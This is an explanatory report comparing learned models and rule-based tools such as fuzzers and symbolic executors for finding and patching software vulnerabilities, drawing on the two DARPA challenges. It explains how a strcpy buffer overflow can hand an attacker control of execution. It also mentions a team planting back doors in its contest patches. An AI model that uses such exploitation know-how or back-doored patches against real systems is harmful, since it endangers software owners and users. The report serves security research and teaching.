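# Learned models and rule-based tools compared on finding and patching software vulnerabilities

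## The tasks in finding and fixing a vulnerability, and the two kinds of tool

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to make the program do what its owner did not allow, such as run a stranger's code or hand over a private file. For decades engineers have found and fixed these flaws with tools that follow rules experts wrote by hand. Models trained on data, above all large language models, now do much of the same work, usually together with the older tools. Two competitions run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, show this change. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016 applied techniques like fuzzing and symbolic execution to simplified programs, while the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025 applied language models to real open-source software.

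Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. Under several of the definitions that the US standards institute NIST lists, a weakness is a vulnerability only if someone could exploit or trigger it.

### A copy with no length check

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[24];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

C stores a string as a run of bytes that ends in a zero byte. The function `strcpy` copies bytes from `name` into `buf` up to and including that zero, without checking whether they fit in the 24 bytes available. A 23-character name fills `buf` exactly, counting the zero, and a 24-character name writes one byte past the end. A 200-character name overwrites whatever the program keeps next to `buf` in memory, which often includes the address where execution resumes after `greet` ends. An attacker who chooses those bytes may therefore be able to choose what code runs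 next. Compilers can add a guard value that catches many such overwrites, but the program then usually exits, so the attacker can still crash it.

The code follows an example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, the entry for this kind of flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks this flaw 11th and the closely related out-of-bounds write 5th. Whether `greet` is a vulnerability depends on the rest of the program. An attacker can exploit the missing check if `name` arrives over a network, but not if it is always a constant that the programmer typed.

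### Five tasks, and which of them a machine can mark

Getting from the missing check to a repaired program involves five tasks: suspect the flaw, trigger it, judge whether the report is real, write a patch, and check the patch. The tasks differ in whether they have an oracle, meaning an automatic test of whether a tool did the task correctly.

To suspect the flaw, a tool names a place and a kind of error, for example, that the `strcpy` in `greet` may write past `buf`. The tool succeeds if the flaw is there. No oracle can confirm this immediately, because the claim concerns inputs that nobody has tried yet. Researchers therefore score tools on collections of code already labelled as flawed or sound.

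The tester triggers the flaw with a proof of vulnerability, an input that anyone can replay. Here, 24 letters are enough. Since `greet` is only a function, the tester also needs a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. *Orion* (2025) describes a harness as receiving raw bytes, converting them to the format that the target expects, and calling the target. A one-byte overflow may leave the program running normally, so testers add a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler builds into a program to stop it and report when it misuses memory or arithmetic. AddressSanitizer, one of the tools that *NIFuzz* (2025) lists, detects reads and writes outside a buffer and uses of memory that the program has already released.

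With a harness and a sanitizer in place, triggering has the best oracle of the five tasks, but that oracle has limits. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines a bug oracle as a program that decides whether one execution violates a specific security policy, so an oracle can miss bugs that violate other policies. AddressSanitizer, for example, does not check for arithmetic overflow, which needs another sanitizer. Missing authorization, fourth on MITRE's 2025 list, typically causes no crash, because the program runs normally while showing data to the wrong person.

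Judging a report means deciding whether an alarm describes a real flaw, and success means deciding correctly. This task has only a partial oracle, because an input that triggers the flaw is strong evidence that the report is true, but failing to find one does not prove it false. *Orion* also warns that poor harnesses cause spurious crashes. For example, suppose the only caller of `greet` cuts every name to 20 characters. A harness that calls `greet` directly with a 24-letter name will crash it, though no user of the real program could.

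A correct patch removes the cause of the flaw and keeps the program's intended behaviour. MITRE suggests replacing `strcpy` with `strncpy`, which takes a maximum number of bytes, but warns that `strncpy` may leave off the closing zero. So `strncpy(buf, name, 24)` stops the overflow, but for a long name it leaves `printf` reading past the end of `buf` until it reaches a zero. Writing `snprintf(buf, sizeof buf, "%s", name)` prevents both errors. It also cuts long names short, which the program's owner may not accept, and no oracle can fully determine what people intended.

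Automatic checks of a patch usually test whether the program still compiles, whether the old proof of vulnerability now runs harmlessly, and whether the project's own tests pass. A patch that passes all three is called plausible, but it may still be incorrect. If someone had patched `greet` to return without printing whenever the name is too long, every test with a short name would still pass. In *SoK*, a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had two experts review two coding agents' patches that had passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other.

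### Rule-based tools

A rule-based tool follows a method that experts wrote by hand. The four kinds that matter here are fuzzers, symbolic executors, static analysers and repair templates.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes most modern fuzzers as a single loop. The fuzzer picks an input from a queue, alters it, runs the program on the result, and keeps the altered input if the run did something new, such as taking a branch that no earlier input had taken. A "black-box" fuzzer records only whether the program crashed. A "grey-box" fuzzer also records some of what happened inside, such as the branches taken, and a "white-box" fuzzer analyses the program's logic in detail. Given `greet` and the starting name "Bob", a fuzzer that repeats and inserts bytes will soon produce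 a name longer than 23 characters, and the sanitizer will stop the program. If the program called `greet` only when four input bytes equalled one fixed value, a blind guess at those bytes would have a 1 in 2³² chance of succeeding.

Symbolic execution gets past that check by treating inputs as unknowns and solving for values that lead down a chosen path. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe the state of such a tool as three things: the next statement, a store σ that maps each variable to an expression over the unknowns, and a formula π that collects the conditions met so far. At a branch on condition *e* the tool splits in two and carries on with π ∧ *e* on one side and π ∧ ¬*e* on the other. When it reaches a dangerous operation, it passes the formula to a constraint solver. For `greet`, call the bytes of the name b₀, b₁ and so on.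 The copy overflows exactly when

b₀ ≠ 0 ∧ b₁ ≠ 0 ∧ … ∧ b₂₃ ≠ 0,

and the solver can answer with 24 copies of the letter A. The four-byte check costs it one more equation.

The main drawback of symbolic execution is the number of paths it must follow. A run of *n* independent branches can produce 2ⁿ paths, and a loop whose exit depends on an unknown, like the one inside `strcpy`, can keep adding more. Engines therefore limit how many times they follow a loop, as *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) notes, so their analysis is incomplete. The method has still been useful in industry. Baldoni and colleagues report that it revealed nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7, bugs that other techniques had missed.

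Static analysis examines code without running it. A static analyser such as CodeQL applies rules that experts wrote. One rule might be to report any `strcpy` into a fixed-size buffer when the source can come from outside the program. The analyser would flag the third line of `greet` at once, without a harness or input. If it does not trace the data back through the caller that cuts names to 20 characters, it will also flag the line in that program, and somebody will have to work out that the alarm is false.

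A repair template is a rule for rewriting code, and MITRE's advice on `strcpy` is close to being one. A template based on it would find a copy into an array of known size and replace it with a bounded copy. This works for `greet`, but it can't fix a vulnerability whose cause is three functions away from the crash.

This report counts fuzzers as rule-based, although chance plays a large part in what they do. People decided how a fuzzer alters an input, which inputs it keeps and when it stops, and those decisions stay the same from one program to the next. Manès and colleagues point out that a fuzzer need not sample its inputs at random. A fuzzer does collect useful inputs as it runs, which looks a little like learning, and some fuzzers also infer a model of the input format. Those that infer a model are near the border between the two kinds of tool, but they still count as rule-based here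 because people wrote the method for using what they collect.

### Learned models

A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. The simplest kind for this work is the classifier, which takes a piece of code and returns a label or a probability that the code is flawed. It would probably mark `greet` as dangerous, because `strcpy` appears so often in dangerous code. The harder test is to put `if (strlen(name) < 24)` in front of the copy, which removes the flaw but barely changes the text. A classifier that has learned to rely on the word `strcpy` will still mark the function as dangerous.

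Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *VulnLLM-R* that earlier models match patterns, generalise poorly and cope only with small functions, and that this is why practitioners kept using CodeQL and the fuzzer AFL++. They are promoting a rival model, so their criticism warrants some caution. To address these weaknesses, they trained a language model to write out its reasoning before its verdict, and they included patched versions of flawed functions in the training data so that the model had to tell the two apart.

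A large language model generates text and code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given `greet`, it can name the flaw, propose a long name that triggers it and write a patch, in a single answer. Nothing in that answer has been compiled or run, so the proposed name may be too short to trigger the flaw, with 22 letters for example.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a compiler, a debugger and code search. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes a cycle in which the agent takes in the current state, chooses an action, executes it, and reasons over the result before choosing again. For `greet`, the agent might write a harness, compile it with AddressSanitizer and run it on the 22-letter name. If nothing happens, it might try a longer name that causes a crash, then edit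 the function, recompile and replay that name.

### Why most systems are hybrids, and what to compare

That agent is already a hybrid system, meaning it combines a learned model with rule-based tools. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge were hybrids too, as are most systems since 2023. They combine the two because each makes up for weaknesses of the other in the five tasks. A language model quickly produces a wide range of guesses with no guarantee that they are correct, and compilers and sanitizers can reject many of the bad ones with very little computation. A fuzzer, in turn, may never generate a valid file in a complicated format, but a language model can often work out the format from the source code and supply a few files to start from.

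This makes most of the evidence poorly suited to comparing models directly with tools. When a hybrid finds a flaw, its fuzzer may have found it without the language model's help. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no learned part, on the 63 flaws in the competition's scored final and triggered 34. Any hybrid with a good fuzzer should find most of those 34 with its language model switched off. A fair comparison measures what the learned part adds to the best rule-based baseline, with the baseline tuned as carefully as the system being tested.

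Two measures do most of the scoring. Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws:

recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws

precision = real flaws reported ÷ all reports

An imaginary program has 200 calls to `strcpy`, of which 10 can overflow. An analyser that flags every call has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. A fuzzer that triggers four of the overflows and reports nothing else has a recall of 40% and a precision of 100%. In principle, exhaustive symbolic execution would score 100% on both, but Baldoni and colleagues doubt that it can scale beyond small applications. Measuring recall requires a count of all the real flaws, which nobody has for a large real program. Precision falls as flaws become rarer in the code, even if the tool stays the same.

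### What spoils a comparison

Comparisons of learned models and rule-based tools regularly go wrong because the tools get unequal budgets, the test flaws were already in the training data, the labels are wrong, or researchers count reports instead of confirmed flaws.

The time budget can change which of two fuzzers performs better. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with a modified version, AFLFast, on `nm`, a standard utility for inspecting compiled programs. Starting from a set of valid inputs, AFL was ahead by a statistically significant margin after 6 hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24. Results also vary by chance. In one pair of runs on `nm`, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found 800, yet the medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) repeats the usual recommendation of 30 runs of 24 hours each and a test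 of significance. Budgets are harder to match between a fuzzer and a language model, because a fuzzer uses processor time and a language model mostly uses paid calls. The AI Cyber Challenge capped each team's spending at $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for model use.

A language model tested on old, public flaws may have trained on the flawed code, the security notice and the fix, in which case a correct answer shows memory more than skill. Fuzzers have a milder version of this problem if their starting inputs come from an earlier campaign against the same program. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of its flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones. Zhang and colleagues chose a language model for their patching tests whose training data ended before the final's challenges existed. Planted flaws can be unnatural, however. A few in the final were backdoors marked with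 the string "flag", which a patcher only had to delete.

The harm from wrong labels is harder to notice. Many collections label every function changed by a security fix as flawed, even if the programmer only renamed a variable in it. Even a careful labeller would struggle with `greet`, because whether it is dangerous depends on its callers. Labelling errors can also spread into training. Nie, Li and colleagues discard examples in which the model that generates their training data reaches the wrong verdict. This filter is sensible, but it relies on the labels being correct.

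Counting reports inflates results more than any of the others, at least where anyone has measured it. One flaw can produce thousands of crashing inputs, and fuzzing papers commonly count those that an automatic rule classes as "unique". Klees and colleagues tested such a rule on `cxxfilt`, a small utility that decodes C++ names. They applied the program's later fixes one by one and noted which inputs stopped crashing it. Nine fixes accounted for all 57,142 "unique" inputs. Grouping crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them inflated the count less, giving about 46 groups per flaw where the first rule might give 500. But roughly 16% of the groups for one flaw also contained crashes from another, so the count could miss a distinct flaw.

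## What rule-based systems achieved in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge avoided several of these faults. Every finalist had the same hardware, the programs were new to all of them, and a team got credit for a flaw only if its proof worked when the organisers ran it. The contest also took place years before language models could write useful code, so it gives a baseline for what rule-based tools can do without their help.

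### The rules

More than 100 teams registered to build a cyber reasoning system, a machine that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), 28 teams took part in the qualifier on 3 June 2015, in which each system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where DARPA awarded prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016). eWeek reported that Mike Walker, who ran the programme, put its total cost at about $55 million.

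MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the archive of the contest, records 82 programs and 96 rounds in the final. Each round allowed 270 seconds for play and at least 30 seconds for the organisers to score it. Each team had 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores, and an air gap prevented people from helping the systems.

The systems received compiled programs without source code. Each program was a small network service, such as one for file transfer or messaging between machines, and its author had planted at least one flaw that let network input corrupt memory. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had reduced to seven system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The seven calls cover exiting, sending, receiving, waiting for data, obtaining memory, releasing it and getting random numbers. Linux has more than 300 calls.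 Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mechanical Phish* that the smaller number mattered because a symbolic executor needs a model of what every call does, and people have to write those models.

In the qualifier, a crash was enough to prove a flaw. In the final, a proof had to either crash the program with two processor registers holding values agreed when the proof was run, or return four bytes from an agreed range of the program's memory. The final therefore required much stronger proof than a sanitizer report provides.

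A security researcher who writes as fuzyll (2016) reconstructed the scoring from DARPA's documents and raw data. For each program in each round,

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

A team's score for each program in each round was 100 times the product of its availability, security and evaluation scores, for a maximum of 400. Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell when a patched program lost functions or used more time or memory. Security was 2, or 1 if a rival's exploit worked against the team's copy. Evaluation rose from 1 towards 2 as the team's own exploits worked against more rivals. A team that neither patched nor attacked a program earned 200 for it in a round when no rival could exploit it, and 100 when one could.

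Installing a patch took the program offline for a round. Rivals also received a copy of every patch one round before it took effect, so they could look for a way around it or use it themselves.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution together

The Shellphish team, from a laboratory at the University of California at Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish around the fuzzer AFL. AFL can gradually build valid inputs for a format that nobody has described to it, but it got stuck at narrow checks like the four-byte one in front of `greet`. The team wrote a tool called Driller to get past them, and it works as follows:

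1. AFL fuzzes the program and saves the inputs that reached new code.
2. Driller runs the program symbolically along the path that each saved input took.
3. At the branches on that path, a constraint solver looks for an input that would go the other way, into code AFL has not reached.
4. AFL receives any such input and starts altering it, now from beyond the check.

Driller examines only paths close to those AFL has already found, so it avoids most of the 2ⁿ paths that make symbolic execution slow.

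ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, built the winning system, Mayhem. Its developers started with symbolic execution, which they had already used to scan the whole Debian Linux distribution. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, recalls that they learned from the contest to stop looking for the single best technique. They added fuzzing and a search for further bugs near each known crash, and had the techniques share results.

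Brumley attributed 67% of the bugs Mayhem found to fuzzing and 33% to symbolic execution, counting each bug under the technique that finally exposed it. Suppose an overflow like the one in `greet` lies behind the four-byte check. The symbolic executor solves for the four bytes, and the fuzzer then lengthens the name until the program crashes. The bug is counted under fuzzing, although a fuzzer alone would have had a 1 in 2³² chance of passing the check with each blind guess. Brumley reports that such handovers happened often, so 33% understates what symbolic execution contributed.

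Trail of Bits, a security firm that entered the qualifier, logged where its crashing inputs came from. According to its *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), a typical crashing input began as recorded network traffic, then passed through the fuzzer, a symbolic executor and the fuzzer again, so neither technique found the bug alone. To measure what each technique adds, a team would have to rerun the system with one of them switched off, and Brumley reports no such run. In *DARPA CGC Recap*, posted to a security mailing list, Aitel (2017) asked whether adding a solver to a fuzzer made it 10% better or 1%, and considered the question still unanswered.

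Xandra, which came second, also paired AFL with a symbolic executor. DARPA supplied a large volume of sample traffic to show the systems how ordinary users behaved, and Xandra used a modified copy of AFL to discard recordings that reached no new code. Many of the useful recordings failed on replay because the server had issued a random login token and expected the user to send it back. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* describes the team's remedy, in which the filter looked for strings that appeared in both the recorded input and the recorded output but not in the new output, then tried replacing them with strings from the new output. The filter needed this special rule and thousands of fast trials to handle a token that a person would recognise immediately.

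The Deep Red team's system, Rubeus, used Cyberdyne, a bug finder from Trail of Bits. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) reports that one of Cyberdyne's fuzzing processes typically ran a million inputs an hour. Another component spliced promising inputs together. The paper gives the example of a game in which the player enters a name and solves a maze, and an overlong name causes an overflow only on the high-score screen. Splicing an input that solves the maze with one that has a long name produces the crash.

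### Hardening and the price of a patch

Binary hardening means adding general protections to a compiled program without knowing whether it has a flaw. Mayhem's protections included:

- guard values like those that compilers can add
- control-flow integrity, which stops execution from jumping to places the original program would never jump to
- random placement of code and data in memory
- a ban on executing data as code

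None of these adds the missing length check to `greet`, so an overlong name will still crash it, but probably before an attacker can take control. Hardening is a rule-based defence because it applies the same rewriting rules to every program.

Mayhem's second kind of patch targeted a specific bug it had found, rewriting that part of the code to include a safety check. Mayhem had already generated tests from the original program, and it replayed them on each candidate patch to measure any loss of function or speed before choosing a patch.

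Mechanical Phish relied on hardening in the final. It encrypted return addresses, applied a looser form of control-flow integrity and checked outgoing data for leaks. To offset the slowdown, it also optimised the programs, most of which had been compiled without optimisation. Commercial software is usually optimised already, so it offers no such gain. The team also put a back door in its patches so that it could break into any rival that copied them, which no maintainer could accept in a real fix.

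In the qualifier, Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs, the second-highest total, but patched 94. Its hardening method checked every memory access that it could not prove safe and ended the program if an access was invalid, so it also protected against flaws that its search had missed. Hardening left 56 of the 94 patched programs with all their functions and 30 with some, while 8 no longer worked.

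DARPA found that the checks increased processor time by a median of 76%. The team's own tools had measured an increase of at most 33%, so the team had concentrated on saving memory instead. By its own measurements it would have scored 106 points and come second, but its official score was 21.36, so it came ninth and missed the final. Mechanical Phish crashed only 42 programs and protected 49, but its patches ran fast enough for it to qualify.

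In the final, a system also had to decide whether each patch was worth installing. A program that no rival could exploit earned 200 points a round unpatched, so patching it lost 200 points for the round it was offline and gained nothing. A program that a rival could exploit earned 100 points a round unpatched. Patching it lost 100 points once and added 100 in every later round, as long as the patch worked and did not slow the program. Brumley writes that even 5% overhead could make a patch a bad choice for Mayhem unless someone seemed to be attacking.

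Attacks were rarer than the teams had feared. A proof succeeded against at least one team in 259 of the 1,422 program-rounds, or about 18%, calculated from fuzyll's totals. Mechanical Phish nevertheless installed patches as soon as it could make acceptable ones. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later simulated other policies for their system. They estimated that it would have won with 271,506 points if it had patched only programs it could itself exploit, and come second with 267,065 if it had never patched. The team made these estimates after losing, but they are consistent with the scoring rules.

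### What the final's scores measured

Such a scoring system could reward doing nothing, and fuzyll calculated the score that a hypothetical idle system would have received. The table lists that score alongside the seven finalists' actual totals.

| System | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| Imaginary idle system | none | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
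| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

The idle total may be a little high, because a proof that arrived after every rival had patched counted as a failure even if it would have worked on an unpatched program. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues estimated 255,678 for the same strategy, which would also have come third. Mayhem itself was idle for roughly the last 30 rounds, after delays in receiving data stopped it from working, but its earlier lead was enough to win. In rounds 9 to 22 it averaged nearly 3,100 points, against about 2,440 for an idle system.

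The number of proven flaws is a better measure of ability than these totals. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017) quotes the figures from a message by Chris Eagle, a co-author of *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' paper on scoring. Teams proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 programs, and in at least 5 of the 20 they found flaws that the programs' authors had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, the type in `greet`. Eagle thought that only one proof involved a genuine corruption of the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. Every program managed its heap with custom code that was new to the systems.

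Mechanical Phish proved flaws in 15 programs, the most of any finalist, while the next best system proved flaws in 11. Mechanical Phish nevertheless finished third, largely because of its patching policy.

No system scored a proof of vulnerability for 62 of the programs, although each had at least one planted flaw. The systems may still have found flaws in them, because crashes no longer counted in the final. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues blame bugs in their own code and a fixed list of techniques that could not set up the earlier steps some flaws require. Time was also short, since each program was guaranteed only 15 rounds in play, a little under an hour and a half. The qualifier allowed a full day and accepted crashes, and the 28 teams together found flaws in more than 99 of its 131 programs.

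It is harder to say how many flaws the systems repaired in the final. Walker counted 421 replacement programs, but many were hardened copies of programs in which the team had found no flaw, so the repair rate can't be calculated from that count. The final's scoring didn't independently test repairs either. In the qualifier, DARPA tested patches against its own proofs of vulnerability for the planted flaws, whereas in the final a team lost security points only if a rival produced a working proof, so a flawed program that nobody could exploit scored the same as a repaired one. Fuzyll still considered the design sound and took the idle system's high score as a sign of how incomplete the real systems were.

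By the third round, about 15 minutes after the start, competing systems had working proofs of vulnerability for two of the 14 programs in play. The round log kept by Lunge Technology, which curates the contest's archive, also lists patches from several teams in that round.

### Whether any finalist used machine learning

Brumley preferred to call Mayhem "autonomous security" rather than artificial intelligence. In IoT World Today's *Startup Creates Application Security Tools to Scale* (2019), he said that automating decisions a person would normally make did not mean using deep neural networks, and he compared the system to an autopilot. The product his company built from Mayhem used fuzzing and symbolic execution.

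The published descriptions of Xandra, Mechanical Phish and Cyberdyne don't mention a model trained on data either. Cyberdyne came closest to using one, with a genetic algorithm that combines and alters inputs and keeps those that run the most new code. Under the definitions used here, it is still rule-based, because its developers chose that measure of success themselves and used trial and error to set the order in which its symbolic executor explored paths. Goodman and Dinaburg add that CodeJitsu, the team behind Galactica, used AFLFast, the modified fuzzer that Klees and colleagues later tested.

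Less is known about the other two finalists. A two-person team at the University of Idaho built Jima, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory mentions only a custom set of tools in its profile of Jima. Little public detail is available about Crspy. One of them could have had a small trained component, but no known result of the contest depended on one.

### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered DEF CON's Capture the Flag, an annual contest between some of the world's best human hacking teams. Walker expected it to come last, and it did, with 72,047 points, 1.8% behind the 14th-placed team's 73,368. Carnegie Mellon's team won with 113,555. Brumley, who was also that team's faculty mentor, notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

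The 1.8% gap in scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The organisers had copied the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge so that its winner could take part, which meant the human teams were competing in the machine's format, on DECREE programs. If the scoring also gave points for untouched programs, every team earned part of its total without skill, and the percentage gap in ability was wider than 1.8%.

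Brumley describes one case in which Mayhem did better than Carnegie Mellon's human players. The players suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced a working proof because it could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow.

Shellphish had also qualified for the human contest, and let Mechanical Phish work alongside its players. The machine recorded how the players interacted with a program while looking for flaws, then used those sessions as starting inputs for its own search. These inputs helped it reach parts of the programs it had not reached alone. With this human help, the machine found more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team discovered. In the later DARPA contest, language models took over some of the work of supplying good starting inputs.

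### From DECREE to real software

The contest's programs were not trivial. Brumley mentions one based on the flaw behind the SQL Slammer worm, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of released samples* describes a practice program that recreated a well-known Windows vulnerability. Trail of Bits found the programs useful enough to port to Linux, and *Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus* (Maroneze, 2019) used more than 240 of the ported programs to test the static analyser Frama-C.

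DARPA had removed much of what makes ordinary software hard to analyse. DECREE programs were mostly small, could not use files or threads, and needed no outside libraries. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say this made it much easier to separate code from data in a compiled program, which their patcher had to do before it could rewrite anything. They doubt that the patcher would work well on large, real programs.

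In August 2016, in an early trial of Cyberdyne on real code, Trail of Bits used it to audit zlib for a fund run by Mozilla. Zlib is a compression library found in most software that compresses data. Goodman and Dinaburg ported zlib to DECREE instead of adapting Cyberdyne to Linux. The port required zlib's source code and changes to its build process. They also wrote the library's harnesses by hand.

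The search itself was automatic, and it found no memory-safety flaws. The auditors concluded that the code they had assessed was very unlikely to contain any. Their coverage figures are a reason for more caution. Cyberdyne's inputs executed 98% of the lines in one of the files where earlier vulnerabilities had appeared, but only 44% of the lines in `deflate.c`, a main compression file. They executed none of the lines in `infback.c` because no harness called it.

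## What language models added in the AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), used real open-source software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams access to language models. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 entrants to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), one of the seven.

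### The final and its scoring

The scored round of the final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and no human could intervene. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges from 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code and included the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in them, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Each team could spend up to $135,000 on computing and language models combined.

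A "full scan" challenge gave the systems 12 hours to search a whole project. A "delta scan" challenge gave them 6 hours and showed them a recent change to the code, which contained any planted flaw. The full scans contained 33 of the planted flaws and the delta scans contained 30.

The tasks differed so much from those of 2016 that comparing the two contests' success rates can't measure progress. The systems now had source code and ready-made harnesses, and a crash under a sanitizer was usually enough to prove a flaw. They no longer had to keep a service running or defend it against rivals. A system that did nothing would have come third in 2016 but would have scored nothing in 2025.

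A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. According to AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), systems could also score by judging alarms written in SARIF, a standard format for the reports of static analysers. The organisers sent out 13 of these alarms, and each correct verdict earned up to 1 point. All three values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A system could earn up to 7 more points by grouping the proof, patch and alarm for the same flaw, but it lost points instead if any link was wrong.

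The organisers then multiplied a system's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions on that challenge that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a system lost almost nothing, at 50% about 6% and at 40% about 13%.

A patch counted as accurate only if it stopped every known proof for its flaw, including those from rival teams. If several patches fixed the same flaws, the organisers kept the smallest set that covered them all and counted the rest as inaccurate. Some "inaccurate" patches may therefore have worked. The table gives the results, with patch accuracy as a share of the patches that counted.

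| System | Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Patch accuracy | Correct verdicts, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 83.8% of 37 | 6 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 79.2% of 24 | 1 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 31.7% of 63 | 5 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 23.3% of 60 | 7 |
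| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 100% of 11 | 9 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 75.0% of 4 | 10 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 33.3% of 3 | 0 |

### How many flaws, and out of how many

Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Andrew Carney, presented these as 77% and 61% of 70 flaws. According to a correction in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), a later review put the total at 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. The same announcement calls the 68% a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched about 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

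Carney also reports 53 challenges and 28 projects, while Zhang and colleagues report 48 and 24. Carney's figures include five challenges that had no harness and did not count towards the score.

In the semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). AIxCC lists the semifinal's five projects as the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. Better language models may account for some of the rise from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final, but the projects and flaws were also different, and the finalists had another year to work on their systems. The semifinal gave credit for a patch only if the same system had also proved the flaw. The organisers dropped this rule for the final. They also switched to projects on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source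 software, so teams didn't have to adapt their systems to each project separately.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, 6 in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 distinct flaws across 10 projects (10 flaws in C and 15 in Java), of which the systems had patched 12. A summary on daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers, gives 27 confirmed flaws. The counts probably differ mainly because of timing. DARPA announced its count with the contest's results, while maintainers were still receiving the reports, whereas the 27 are described as confirmed after two security groups had verified and disclosed them.

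Most of the 25 cases seem minor. In 14 of the 15 Java cases, the program ran out of memory or stack space, which usually lets an attacker do no more than crash it. Four of the 10 C cases were arithmetic overflows, and only two were buffer overflows like the one in `greet`.

The average cost per task also depends on what is counted. DARPA put it at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defines a "task" as any successful proof, patch, verdict or grouping, and gives the teams' total spending as $359,000. At $152 each, that implies about 2,360 successes, so the average must include many duplicate proofs. Lacrosse alone generated more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it crashed. The accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues publish imply only about 430 successes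 once duplicates are removed, or roughly $830 each. Divided among the 43 planted flaws that at least one system patched, total spending comes to about $8,300 per flaw. None of these figures includes the engineers' pay.

### What the systems found that fuzzing missed

To see what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues measured how many flaws ordinary fuzzing would have found. They ran many copies of a fuzzer in parallel that shared useful inputs, with 16 processor cores for each harness. Each run lasted up to six hours, and they counted a flaw as found if any of three runs triggered it.

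| | Planted flaws | Fuzzing alone | Only the competing systems | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone found 75% of the C flaws and 17% of the Java flaws. The organisers deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to trigger, including most of those in Wireshark, because they wanted to test patching and the recognition of duplicates. Many of the Java flaws needed elaborate input, and several made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The contest's design therefore explains part of the gap between the languages.

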